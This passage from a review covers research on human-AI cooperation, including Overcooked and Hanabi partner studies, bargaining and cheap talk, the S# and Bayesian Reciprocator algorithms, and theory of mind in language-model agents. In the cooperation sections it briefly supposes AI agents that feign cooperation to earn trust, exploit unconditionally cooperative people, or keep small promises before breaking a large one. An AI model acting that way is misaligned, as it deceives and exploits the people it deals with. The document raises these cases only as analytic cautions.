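A varied set of practice partners can still lack important habits. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) examined agents trained with varied partners by four methods: Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and the later MEP, HSP and COLE. As well as the score, they measured how often one partner's action made the other's possible, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They counted a handover as constructive if the onion ended up in a delivered soup and the cooks had not just passed it back and forth.

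Thirty-one people played in two kitchens. In one, a wall of counters separated the cooks, so they had to pass things to each other. In the other, each cook could make soup alone, but passing onions over the counter was quicker than carrying them around it.

| Agent | Score, handovers optional | Constructive handovers | Human attempts ignored | Score, handovers required | Constructive handovers | Human attempts ignored |
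|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Teams with more constructive handovers scored higher in the kitchen where the cooks needed each other (a correlation of 0.81), but the correlation was only 0.19 in the kitchen where they did not. A good score in the second kitchen can therefore come from two cooks working separately, or from a person who does most of the work.

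Working separately is fine if it earns the highest possible reward, but these agents also failed to cooperate when cooperation would have earned more. When a scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter for them, the FCP and HSP agents ignored every onion and earned nothing.

In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues gave agents a bonus for constructive handovers during training. The agents made more of these handovers with their training partners, but the teams' scores stayed about the same. The bonus may still help agents work with a person who expects handovers, though the experiment did not include people.

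### When people dislike a partner that scores well

People's scores with an AI partner may also not match how much they like playing with it. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules. The players did not know which was which. The other-play agent was the best available at playing with unfamiliar agents, so the researchers expected people to score higher with it and to prefer it.

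The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot and rated it better on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and how well they understood their partner. According to MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learning agent unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

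A likely reason is that SmartBot uses conventions common among human players, and many of the participants were experienced. SmartBot follows fixed rules and does not work out what an individual player thinks, so its familiar conventions seem to have made it a more comfortable partner than an agent that had learned to avoid conventions. With only 29 players, however, the study could have missed a moderate difference in scores.

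Similarly, in the cooking study by Strouse and colleagues, teams did about equally well with the agent trained with a model that imitated people and the agent from a population that learned together, but people significantly preferred the first.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, repeated the Hanabi experiment with 241 people and eight agents. A person's score with an agent again predicted only weakly how much they liked it. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with other AI agents, and how often it made plainly good moves or plainly bad ones, such as discarding a card it knew it could play. Players may hold such a mistake against an agent even if the team recovers.

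These preferences matter for optimal cooperation if people can choose their partner, because an agent that would earn a high reward earns nothing if the person switches it off.

### When both partners adapt

So far, the agent's practice partners have followed fixed policies. People change their policies in response to the agent, so the two can keep adjusting in ways that clash, like two people on a pavement who keep stepping to the same side. One of them has to stop adjusting, and the agent needs some idea of whether the person will.

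In 2016, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed a simple model of this, the bounded-memory adaptation model, which *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) restates. The model assumes that people base their decisions on only the last few steps. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) applies it to a person and a robot turning a table together, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If the two disagree, the person switches to the robot's direction at the next step with probability α, which ranges from 0 for someone who never gives way to 1 for someone who always does. The robot has to estimate α from how the person responds.

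Suppose that turning the table the robot's way earns 10 points, turning it the person's way earns 7, and each step of disagreement loses 1. If the robot insists, the person takes 1/α steps on average to switch, so the pair earns an average of 10 − 1/α. Insisting is worthwhile if α is above 1/3. With α = 0.8, the pair earns 8.75 on average. With α = 0.2, it earns only 5, so the robot should give way at once and earn 7.

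Now suppose that half of all people have α = 0.8 and half have α = 0.2, and the robot doesn't know which kind it has met. Always insisting earns 6.9 on average, and giving way at once earns 7. The best plan is to insist for one step and then give way if the person has not switched:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 − 1 = 7.5.

Someone who holds out has an 80% chance of being the stubborn kind, and insisting for another step would slightly lower the expected reward. *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) adds that people may lose trust in a robot that keeps overruling them and stop using it, which is another reason to give way.

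The robot needs only a very small partner model here, an estimate of how readily the person switches.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to handle adaptive partners without giving them a formula for how people adapt. The experiments used a version of Overcooked in which two cooks must settle on one of three salads without communicating. Agents that learned together succeeded every time with their training partners but only 19% of the time with agents from other training runs. Some pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same salad.

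NestRL trains agents one level at a time:

- **Level 0** partners follow fixed policies, each with its own recipe.
- **Level 1** agents practise with level-0 partners and learn to adapt to them.
- **Level 2** agents practise with level-1 partners, which can still react to what happens in a game but no longer learn from one game to the next.

The agents developed different roles that nobody had programmed. Level-1 agents learned to wait and see what their partner was making, and committed to a recipe after their partner in 86% of games. Level-2 agents learned that their partners would wait, so they committed first in 80% of games. When partners could make only some of the recipes, level-2 agents picked up an ingredient and held it to see how the partner reacted.

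The level-2 agent succeeded in 82% of games with unfamiliar adaptive partners, compared with 63% for the same design trained only with fixed partners. Nested training also raised the success rates of five other designs, from 35–56% to 68–92%. However, the test partners had the same kind of training as the level-1 practice partners, which gave nested training an advantage in this test.

The results with people therefore matter more. Twenty-five participants played ten games with the NestRL agent and ten with an agent trained by PACE, the strongest rival method. They completed 79.6% of the games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Over each series of five games, results improved with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. Participants also felt less time pressure with NestRL and rated it more adaptive. The two agents differed in design as well as training, so this comparison cannot show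 how much of the gain came from practising with adaptive partners.

Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no learning method can succeed with every adaptive partner. This limit applies to NestRL, which covers only partners who adapt roughly as level-1 agents do. NestRL fits the finding of Mon-Williams and colleagues that agents form partner models mainly when they can influence what the partner does. A level-2 agent has this influence because its partners adapt to its behavior.

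Training in levels does not by itself prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues tried it in Hanabi with up to five levels, and separately trained agents never averaged more than 2.5 points together. A later method, off-belief learning, starts with an agent that relies only on the rules and the visible cards, ignoring what its partner might be trying to signal. Each further level learns to play with the one below. When Siu and colleagues tested the fourth level in 2025, it averaged 23.9 points with separately trained versions of itself, but only 13.5 with agents built by other methods. Reasoning about the partner in levels can therefore help agents with the same training coordinate reliably, yet leave them poorly prepared for partners who learned differently.

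### The same policy at two speeds

Some failures that look like a misunderstanding between partners may come from differences in speed. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their planning agent often failed because it expected its partner to move as efficiently as possible, while people moved much more slowly. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) tested the effect of speed directly in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* by taking one Overcooked agent trained by self-play and changing only how often it acted. In their first study it acted on every frame of the game, and in the second it waited between actions for as long as people typically do.

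They recruited 436 people online and kept 300 after exclusions. Of these, 124 played in 62 human pairs, 91 played with the fast agent and 85 with the slow one. Each person played 20 games. The researchers divided the number of soups that human–AI teams delivered by the number that human pairs or AI pairs delivered, whichever was higher. A ratio above 1 would mean that the mixed teams did best.

The ratio was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slow one. Part of the increase came from the lower standard that the mixed team had to meet when the agent was slowed. Two fast agents together did far better than two people, while two slow agents only matched them. At either speed, mixed teams delivered fewer soups than pairs of people did.

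The evidence was clearer that the slower agent changed how the partners divided the work. With the fast agent, people did more of every task than the agent did. The slow agent concentrated on putting onions in the pot, while people did more of the plating and delivering. The work was also split more evenly with the slow agent, a statistically significant difference.

The agent had trained only with copies of itself that acted as often as it did, so a slow human partner was unfamiliar in the first study. It learned nothing new about people between the two studies, so a better partner model cannot explain the change. Roessling and colleagues suggest training agents with partners of many different speeds, which would add speed to the ways Fictitious Co-Play already varies its training partners.

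## Cooperating when the two may want different things

The cooks in Overcooked and the partners in Hanabi share one score, so neither can gain at the other's expense. But many AI agents act for someone other than the person they deal with. A supplier's agent might arrange deliveries with the owner of the online shop, who may not know what the supplier has told the agent to achieve. *Worse Together* (2026) lists other cases, such as researchers who share a computing budget and personal assistants that arrange a group booking. In its four test environments, giving each user a separate agent often led to worse results than using one coordinator. Conflicting interests were not the only obstacle, since the causes also included unfinished work and requests that never reached the agent.

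When the partners have separate rewards, they no longer have a single score to maximise. A common substitute is the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two partners' gains over what each could guarantee alone.

### How doubt can stop two willing partners

Suppose that the owner and the supplier's agent each decide whether to share their real sales and stock figures. The first number in each cell is the owner's payoff and the second is the supplier's:

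| | Agent shares | Agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Owner shares | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Owner holds back | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both sides do best if both share, but a side that shares alone weakens its position when they negotiate the price. If the owner thinks the agent will share with probability q, sharing earns 4q on average and holding back earns 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Sharing is therefore better only if q is above 2/3.

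These payoffs assume the supplier wants a long partnership. The supplier might instead want only the highest price, in which case its agent would hold back whatever the owner did. If the owner thinks there is a 40% chance of this, the owner should hold back. An agent that expects the owner to hold back will do the same, even if its supplier wants a partnership, and each side gets 2 instead of 4.

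Much smaller doubts can have the same effect if people differ in how sure they need to be. Suppose that on each side, 10% always hold back, 20% share only if they are at least 95% sure that the other will, 30% need to be 75% sure, and 40% need to be 50% sure. At most 90% will share, so those who need 95% hold back. That leaves at most 70%, so those who need 75% hold back too. That leaves at most 40%, so those who need 50% also hold back. Everyone who knows these figures therefore holds back, although 90% would have shared with a partner who was certain to do the same.

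Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied this problem with two players who each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all players prefer that neither side arms, but want weapons if the other side gets them. Under some conditions, a small chance of meeting a player who always arms makes an arms race certain. But if such players are rare enough, non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero.

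Economists call such messages cheap talk, and they do not always help. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent is willing to share, and the agent proposes that both sides share. If every willing agent would propose this but only half of the unwilling ones would, the probability rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75, and the owner should share. If every unwilling agent would propose it too, the probability stays at 60% and the owner should hold back. An agent that wants only a high price has good reason to propose sharing, because it gains from seeing the owner's figures. Promises are more believable when the two sides will deal with each other again, because the owner can respond to a broken promise.

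### An algorithm that makes promises and keeps them

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, looked for an algorithm that could cooperate in many repeated games. They compared 25 existing algorithms across 144 types of game with two players and two actions. Only S++ was among the best on all six measures, in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds.

One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player earns more by defecting, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The tit-for-tat strategy copies the partner's last move. A generous form of it works well in this game but was not consistently effective in the others.

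S++ starts by computing a set of simple strategies, called experts, from the rules of the game. In the studies with people it had 13. Ten of these each aim for a particular division of the rewards, and five of the ten also punish a partner who departs from it. S++ then repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the highest reward that each expert could achieve.
2. It rules out experts whose estimate is below α, the reward per round that it currently treats as achievable.
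3. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for m rounds.
4. It changes α to λ^m α + (1 − λ^m) R, where R is the average reward in those rounds and λ is between 0 and 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, α might start at 3. If λ^m is 0.9 and both players defect, α falls only to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. S++ therefore keeps attempting mutual cooperation for some time before it accepts a lower payoff.

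This worked well between copies of S++ but not with people. In four repeated games, S++ and its human partner reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with each other either.

Crandall and colleagues then added cheap talk and called the result S#. Before each round, both players can send messages from a fixed list, such as proposing a plan, accepting one or making a threat. S# derives its messages from the expert it is following. It also considers only experts that fit the partner's latest proposal, unless none of those could reach α.

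Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played three games without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between two people and between a person and S#. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020) notes that without messages, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people.

Pairs of S# agents cooperated more often than pairs of people or pairs of a person and S#. Even without messages, they did as well as pairs of people who could exchange messages. The difference arose largely because many people defected after cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and many broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if people had done neither and changed nothing else.

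In a 2017 preprint, Crandall and colleagues stressed that S# achieved this "without complex opponent modeling or higher-order theories of mind". That is good evidence that simple signals can replace such models. But S# needs repeated rounds to learn, and an agent that deals with a person only once does not have them.

### Judging a partner by what it gives

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, took the opposite approach. Their Bayesian Reciprocator infers what its partner values, and it values the partner's payoff only as far as it believes that the partner follows the same rule. With two players, it maximises

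U = own payoff + B × partner's payoff,

where B is the probability it gives to the partner being a Bayesian Reciprocator too.

Suppose an AI uses this rule with a person. They take turns, and on each turn the player can either give up 1 so that the other gets 3, or keep everything. As in the paper, the AI starts with a 50% probability that the person is a reciprocator. It assigns 25% each to the person being an altruist, who values both payoffs equally, and being selfish. Assume also that both players do the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time.

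The person moves first and keeps. A reciprocator with the same starting beliefs would have valued giving at −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and would have meant to give, as would an altruist. The AI's belief that the person is a reciprocator therefore falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17.

Giving is now worth −1 + 0.17 × 3 ≈ −0.5 to the AI, so it keeps as well.

The same action means something else if the AI moved first and kept by mistake. A reciprocating person would then have only a 17% belief in the AI and would keep in return. When the person keeps, the AI's belief becomes

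(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64.

The AI now values giving at 0.93, so it gives. Its gift restores a reciprocating person's belief in the AI to 50%, which is enough for that person to give next. Two players using tit-for-tat would have gone on keeping until one of them made another mistake. To repair the damage, the AI and the person each had to consider what the other believed about them.

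Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated populations whose members tend to copy whoever has the highest payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, its rivals included tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which changes its action after a bad result. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, players who always defected took over unless mistakes were rare, games were long or the benefits of cooperation were very large. When it was added, it became the most common strategy in nearly all the conditions tested, and average payoffs rose in those conditions. The other cooperative strategies broke down when more than 10% of actions were mistakes, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still did best when 20–30% were.

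It needs some time to learn about its partner. In a separate set of games with changing payoffs, selfish players won if each pair met fewer than three times.

The simulations also made it easier to infer a partner's values than it would be in practice. The Bayesian Reciprocator began with a complete list of the kinds of player it could meet. The selfish players considered only the current round, whereas a selfish AI that plans ahead could give for a while to earn trust, then stop once it had more to gain by stopping. The tournaments included neither S++ nor human players, so they do not show whether inferring a partner's values works better than S#'s promises.

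### Learning to cooperate when payoffs are private

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, asked what an AI must know beforehand if neither side can see the other's payoffs. They considered an established group, such as the people in one profession, and made two assumptions about its members:

- Each member does nearly as well over a game as the best single action would have done against the partner's moves.
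- Any two members do nearly as well together as in some efficient equilibrium. In an equilibrium neither side gains by changing its policy alone, and an efficient one is an equilibrium that no other beats for both sides.

Without the first condition, Loftin and Oliehoek's 2022 impossibility theorem would apply. Loftin and colleagues proved that even with both conditions, an AI cannot be sure of cooperating with members of the group unless it has prior data about them.

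The reason is that a group can rely on an arbitrary code. Two members might use their first few moves to signal what they want, and then play the equilibrium that suits them both. A newcomer who gets the code wrong faces a partner who protects their own payoff and may never reveal what they want.

Suppose each player has two actions and the handshake lasts five rounds, with all 2^10 = 1,024 sequences of joint moves equally likely. An AI that has seen recordings of half the sequences has a 50% chance of needing one it has not seen. It would then have a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its own five moves correctly, so overall it fails about 48% of the time.

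The two conditions reduce how much data the AI needs. Loftin and colleagues describe an AI that copies the recorded players only until the pair has reached a good pattern of play. It then commits to a fixed strategy, chosen so that a partner who responds in the best way earns about as much, on average, as under that pattern. A partner who meets the first condition will earn nearly that much. If the AI copies others for n rounds, the main factor in the amount of data needed is N^(2(n+1)), where N is the number of actions. With two actions, this factor is 4,096 for five rounds and more than 10^60 for 100.

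These guarantees are weaker than they may seem. The recordings must include what each player wanted, which is often unknown. The measure of success is the partner's payoff, not the AI's. Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma also counts as success, because it is the only equilibrium.

### When people know or suspect that AI is involved

The people who played with S# did not know what their partner was. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either S++ or another person. They told about half the players the truth about their partner and gave the rest false information.

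People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and in 41% with another person. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less if they believed their partner was a bot, which cancelled the advantage of S++. The difference was not significant in the first round, but it was in the second, whatever the partner had done in the first, and it lasted for the rest of the game. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but telling them this made no difference.

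People who knew that S++ was a bot defected more, which lowered its α further and made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. People who expect an AI not to cooperate can therefore make it less likely to cooperate.

Conversation may remove this penalty. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the chatbot GPT-5.2. Cooperation rose from 49% without communication to 84% when people could chat with it before each game. That was no lower than with a human partner. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise concludes that cooperation in groups of people and AI depends on how members behave, not on whether they are human or AI.

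People may also cooperate less when other people could be using AI. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) compared 161 people who were not allowed to use AI themselves. Half knew that nobody in their group of four was allowed to use it, and the other half knew that some of the others might.

Each person in a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or put in a common pot. A token kept was worth 1 coin to its owner, and a token in the pot paid 0.4 coins to each member. If everyone contributed everything, each would get 32 coins instead of 20, but each person could gain by contributing less. People contributed 9.53 tokens on average when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might use it (p = 0.042).

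In another game, each person divided 20 hours between a private project and a joint one. An hour on the private project earned 1 coin. The joint project paid everyone 1.6 coins for each hour put in by the member who contributed least. When others might use AI, average time on the joint project fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4 (p = 0.031). Atella-Suri and Kube had expected it to rise, because people would learn from good advice that everyone earns the most when all members put in 20 hours.

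Small doubts about the others can make it not worthwhile to put in 20 hours in this game. If the others put in either 20 hours or none, putting in 20 is worthwhile only if the chance that all three do so is above 1/1.6 = 62.5%. If each is 80% likely to do so, that chance is 51%, which is too low. Doubts about AI advice were also reasonable. When Atella-Suri and Kube put the problem to two chatbots 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended no hours 81 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended all 20 hours 95 times.

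Most people remained willing to contribute more if others did (73% when nobody could use AI and 80% when others might). Their beliefs about what others would do or approve of changed more. People played each game only once, so they could not find out whether their doubts were justified. Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which cooperation fell when people knew that AI was making their partner's decision, but not when they were unsure whether it was.

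### What the person needs to know about the agent

People can't reliably predict what a partner will do from knowing only that it is an AI or uses one. People expected too little of S++, and two chatbots gave opposite advice about the same game. People can also trust an AI too readily. Anwar and Georgalos found that after chatting, people tended to return a human partner's cooperation or defection but to cooperate with GPT-5.2 whatever it did. This was fairly safe because GPT-5.2 started by cooperating and rarely defected first. But an agent instructed to get the highest price could exploit someone who cooperates regardless of what it does.

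In the delivery example, the owner needs to know whether the supplier's agent is more than two-thirds likely to share, not how it reasons. That likelihood depends mainly on what the supplier wants from the agent. A statement from the supplier would help only if the owner had some reason to believe it. A record of kept promises is better evidence, but building one takes repeated dealings, and a patient supplier could keep small promises to win trust before breaking a large one. None of the experiments with people varied whom the AI was acting for, so they don't show how well people would use that information.

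## Whether theory of mind in language-model agents helps the people they work with

Language models now do very well on written tests of theory of mind. In a typical question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, then Anne moves the marble to a box. The model is asked where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) report accuracy of up to 95.94% across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, using a method in which the model reconstructs what a person observes, believes and intends.

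In such a test, the model only observes Sally and never has to help her, so a high score doesn't show whether she would benefit from working with it.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what others will do or think literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to them. ("Literal" has a different meaning here than in "literal AI".) They measure the second ability by regret, the average reward that an agent loses per round by not playing the best response to its partner:

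regret = (1/T) Σ (r\*_t − r_t),

where T is the number of rounds, r_t is what the agent earned in round t, and r\*_t is what the best response would have earned.

In their simplest test, a language model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a program that always makes the same move. A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the program always plays rock, an agent that always plays paper has a regret of 0, and one that picks at random has a regret of 1. The researchers also asked each model to predict the program's next move.

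| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple program that counts past moves | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 70B predicted its opponent's next move almost perfectly but still did hardly better than chance. Models like it tended to play all three moves about equally often. This is the safest policy against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it makes no use of what the model has learned about its current opponent. The prediction and the move were requested in separate prompts, so nothing forced the model to use its prediction when choosing a move.

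These models date from 2023, and current ones would probably do much better at such a simple game. But in the harder block-building task studied by Bila and colleagues, three models from 2025 showed a similar gap. They were less confident about the less predictable speaker's instructions, yet this hardly affected when they asked questions.

An agent can adapt well without predicting anything. In rock paper scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, a player who repeats any winning move and otherwise tries the next move on a list will settle on paper within three rounds. Riemer and colleagues therefore don't require an explicit model of the partner for functional theory of mind.

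### A shared kitchen with real people

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a theory-of-mind module makes an agent a better partner for people. The agent used GPT-4o mini and cooked burgers with a person in a version of Overcooked. Correct orders earned 15 to 25 points, and missed or wrong orders lost 10. Because the burgers shared ingredients, a single action rarely revealed which burger a partner was making.

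The researchers could switch the module on or off. Every 75 steps of a 500-step game, it reviewed the game so far and wrote a short note on the person's habits, such as whether they preferred preparing ingredients or serving, and on how the agent should adjust. The agent used this note to choose its actions and write its messages.

The analysis covers 68 people, who each played three games with the module on and three with it off. They knew there were two agents but not how the agents differed. In one group both the person and the agent could send messages, in two groups only one of them could, and in the last group neither could. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

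| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Agent only | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Person only | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Neither | 177.22 | 180.83 |

The module made no significant difference in any group. Across all 68 people, it changed the average best score by about −0.2 points.

The theory-of-mind module did change how people saw the agent. When it was on, they agreed more strongly that the agent understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation (p < 0.001). They also agreed slightly more strongly that they understood the agent. Many judged the agent's understanding by whether its actions complemented theirs instead of repeating them. The agent's share of the work also rose, but only by two percentage points.

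Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues had tested the agent with a rule-based partner. It averaged 136 points over ten games with the module and 115.5 over ten games without it. They call the improvement significant, but the scores varied so much that a standard t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.12.

*DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) offers further evidence that a theory-of-mind module can help. The agent inferred its partner's knowledge, working style and intentions, and it scored higher than a version without the module in all three Overcooked kitchens. A person controlled the partner but had to follow a fixed strategy.

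People who are free to adapt can make up for an agent that misreads them, which a partner with a fixed strategy cannot do. For instance, a person can fetch lettuce when they see the agent already cooking the beef. This could explain why the theory-of-mind module made no difference to the scores in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

The experiment's design may also have hidden a benefit of theory of mind. Taking only the best of three games leaves out the worse ones, in which a more attentive partner might help most. Even with the module off, the agent regularly reviewed the game and considered how to coordinate better with the person. The experiment therefore compared an agent that explicitly modelled its partner with one that could already adapt to some extent.

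Sending messages did not make up for a lack of modelling in this experiment. The group without messages scored highest, and the group in which both sides could write scored lowest. People had to click a button with the mouse to send a message while using the keyboard to cook, and most averaged less than one message per game. They said that writing added to their workload and that the agent's messages were hard to follow, so they mostly watched what it did.

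### Whether better test scores carry over to conversations

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, took four methods that raise scores on theory-of-mind tests and adapted them to conversation. Two change only the prompt, with one asking the model to think ahead about what might happen next and the other asking it to take the user's perspective. The other two train the model further on theory-of-mind stories, by imitating good answers or by reinforcement learning. The researchers applied these methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, but could not use reinforcement learning with GPT-4o.

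With simulated users, none of the methods significantly improved results on mathematics, physics, moral reasoning, coding or document editing. On the first three subjects combined, GPT-4o scored 83.2% unmodified and between 82.6% and 83.4% with the methods. Llama scored 71.4% unmodified and between 69.6% and 71.0% with them. One version of Llama dropped significantly in physics, from 74.8% to 68.2%.

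The methods helped more with emotional support. In one set of simulated counselling conversations, both prompts raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58, with clear gains in listening and empathy. But training Llama by reinforcement learning lowered its ethical conduct rating by 0.35 in one set of conversations and 0.40 in another.

One hundred people then discussed a problem of their choice, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, they ranked replies from different versions of the same model without knowing which version wrote each reply. The four versions of GPT-4o had average ranks between 2.43 and 2.56, compared with 2.5 for random ranking (p = 0.52). The five versions of Llama had average ranks between 2.88 and 3.09, compared with 3 for random ranking (p = 0.94).

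Gong and colleagues suggest that the gains were too small for people to notice, or that people's preferences differed so much that they cancelled out. The study was also poorly suited to detecting gradual adaptation, because each round continued from the reply the person had ranked first, and a different version could have written that reply each time. Only simulated users did the mathematics and coding, so the study didn't test whether real people would get more done with these methods.

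### People who consider what the AI knows

The person's theory of mind may matter as well as the AI's. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without an AI. They scored 29 percentage points higher with GPT-4o than alone, and 23 points higher with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

To compare people who answered different questions, they used item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. In the simplest model of this kind, the probability of a correct answer is

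P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Someone with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. A person who was given only hard questions therefore doesn't look less able just because they made more mistakes.

Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to work alone and ability to work with AI, and found that the two were distinct. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI, but no better alone. When a person did this more than usual, the AI's replies also tended to be better.

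This skill was measured from what people wrote to the AI, according to *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post by the makers of a tool that evaluates how people work with AI. Signs of the skill included telling the AI "I'm a beginner in physics" or asking whether the AI could be wrong. Typing a few keywords, as if into a search engine, counted as a sign against it.

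People who reason well about other minds did better at answering questions when they worked with an AI, but not when they worked alone, so general problem-solving ability is unlikely to explain the correlation. Something else that matters only with an AI, such as experience with chatbots, could still explain it.

Suppose half of the people are experienced and get 80% of the questions right with AI, while the rest get 60%. Suppose also that 75% of the experienced people and 25% of the others consider what the AI knows when they write messages, and that this has no effect on their accuracy. People who do this will average 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%, and people who don't will average 65%. The ten-point gap arises only because more of the first group are experienced, so teaching everyone to consider what the AI knows wouldn't raise accuracy.

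Comparing a person with themselves removes this problem, because their experience hardly changes from one question to the next. However, their interest and prior knowledge still vary with the question. A good reply can also lead to a more thoughtful next message, rather than the other way around. An experiment that taught perspective-taking to a random half of the participants would settle the matter, at least for the kind of teaching used.

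Even if the messages help, the person may not need a model of the AI to write them. "I'm a beginner in physics" is useful information whatever the writer thinks about the AI. A habit of always stating one's level might work nearly as well as modeling the AI, like the rule "always state the purpose" in the trip example.

### Training a model to anticipate the user's reply

A model is more likely to use its predictions if its training links them to what it does next. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks for an email about a delayed delivery. The assistant writes a draft that leaves out the new date, predicts that the owner will ask for it, and adds it before showing the owner the draft. If the assistant doesn't know the date, it should ask, because predicting the owner's reply won't supply it.

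A conversation works as follows:

1. The assistant makes a short plan, then decides whether to ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft that the user saw.
2. If it writes a draft, it keeps it hidden and predicts how the user would reply.
3. A fixed set of rules checks whether the predicted reply sounds satisfied. If it doesn't, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, for up to three revisions.
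4. The user sees the final draft and replies.

In training, another language model plays the user. After each conversation, this simulated user also replies to the hidden drafts, so the assistant can compare every prediction with a reply. The prediction loss is the average of −log P over the words of those replies, where P is the probability the assistant gave each word. For example, −log P is 0.69 when P is 50% and 0.11 when P is 90%.

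The assistant also learns from how well the conversations went. It tries each task several times, and training makes the choices from conversations with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

R = task score − 0.01 × effort,

where both terms lie between 0 and 1, and effort depends on the number of turns and the length of the messages. The penalty looks tiny, but it decides which conversation counts as better whenever several reach the same task score. Training adds the two learning signals together, with a limit that keeps prediction from dominating.

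Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three kinds of task. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved, the percentage of software tests passed, and how closely a document's wording matched a reference text, scored out of 100.

| Version | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Trained on the reward, without hidden drafts | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
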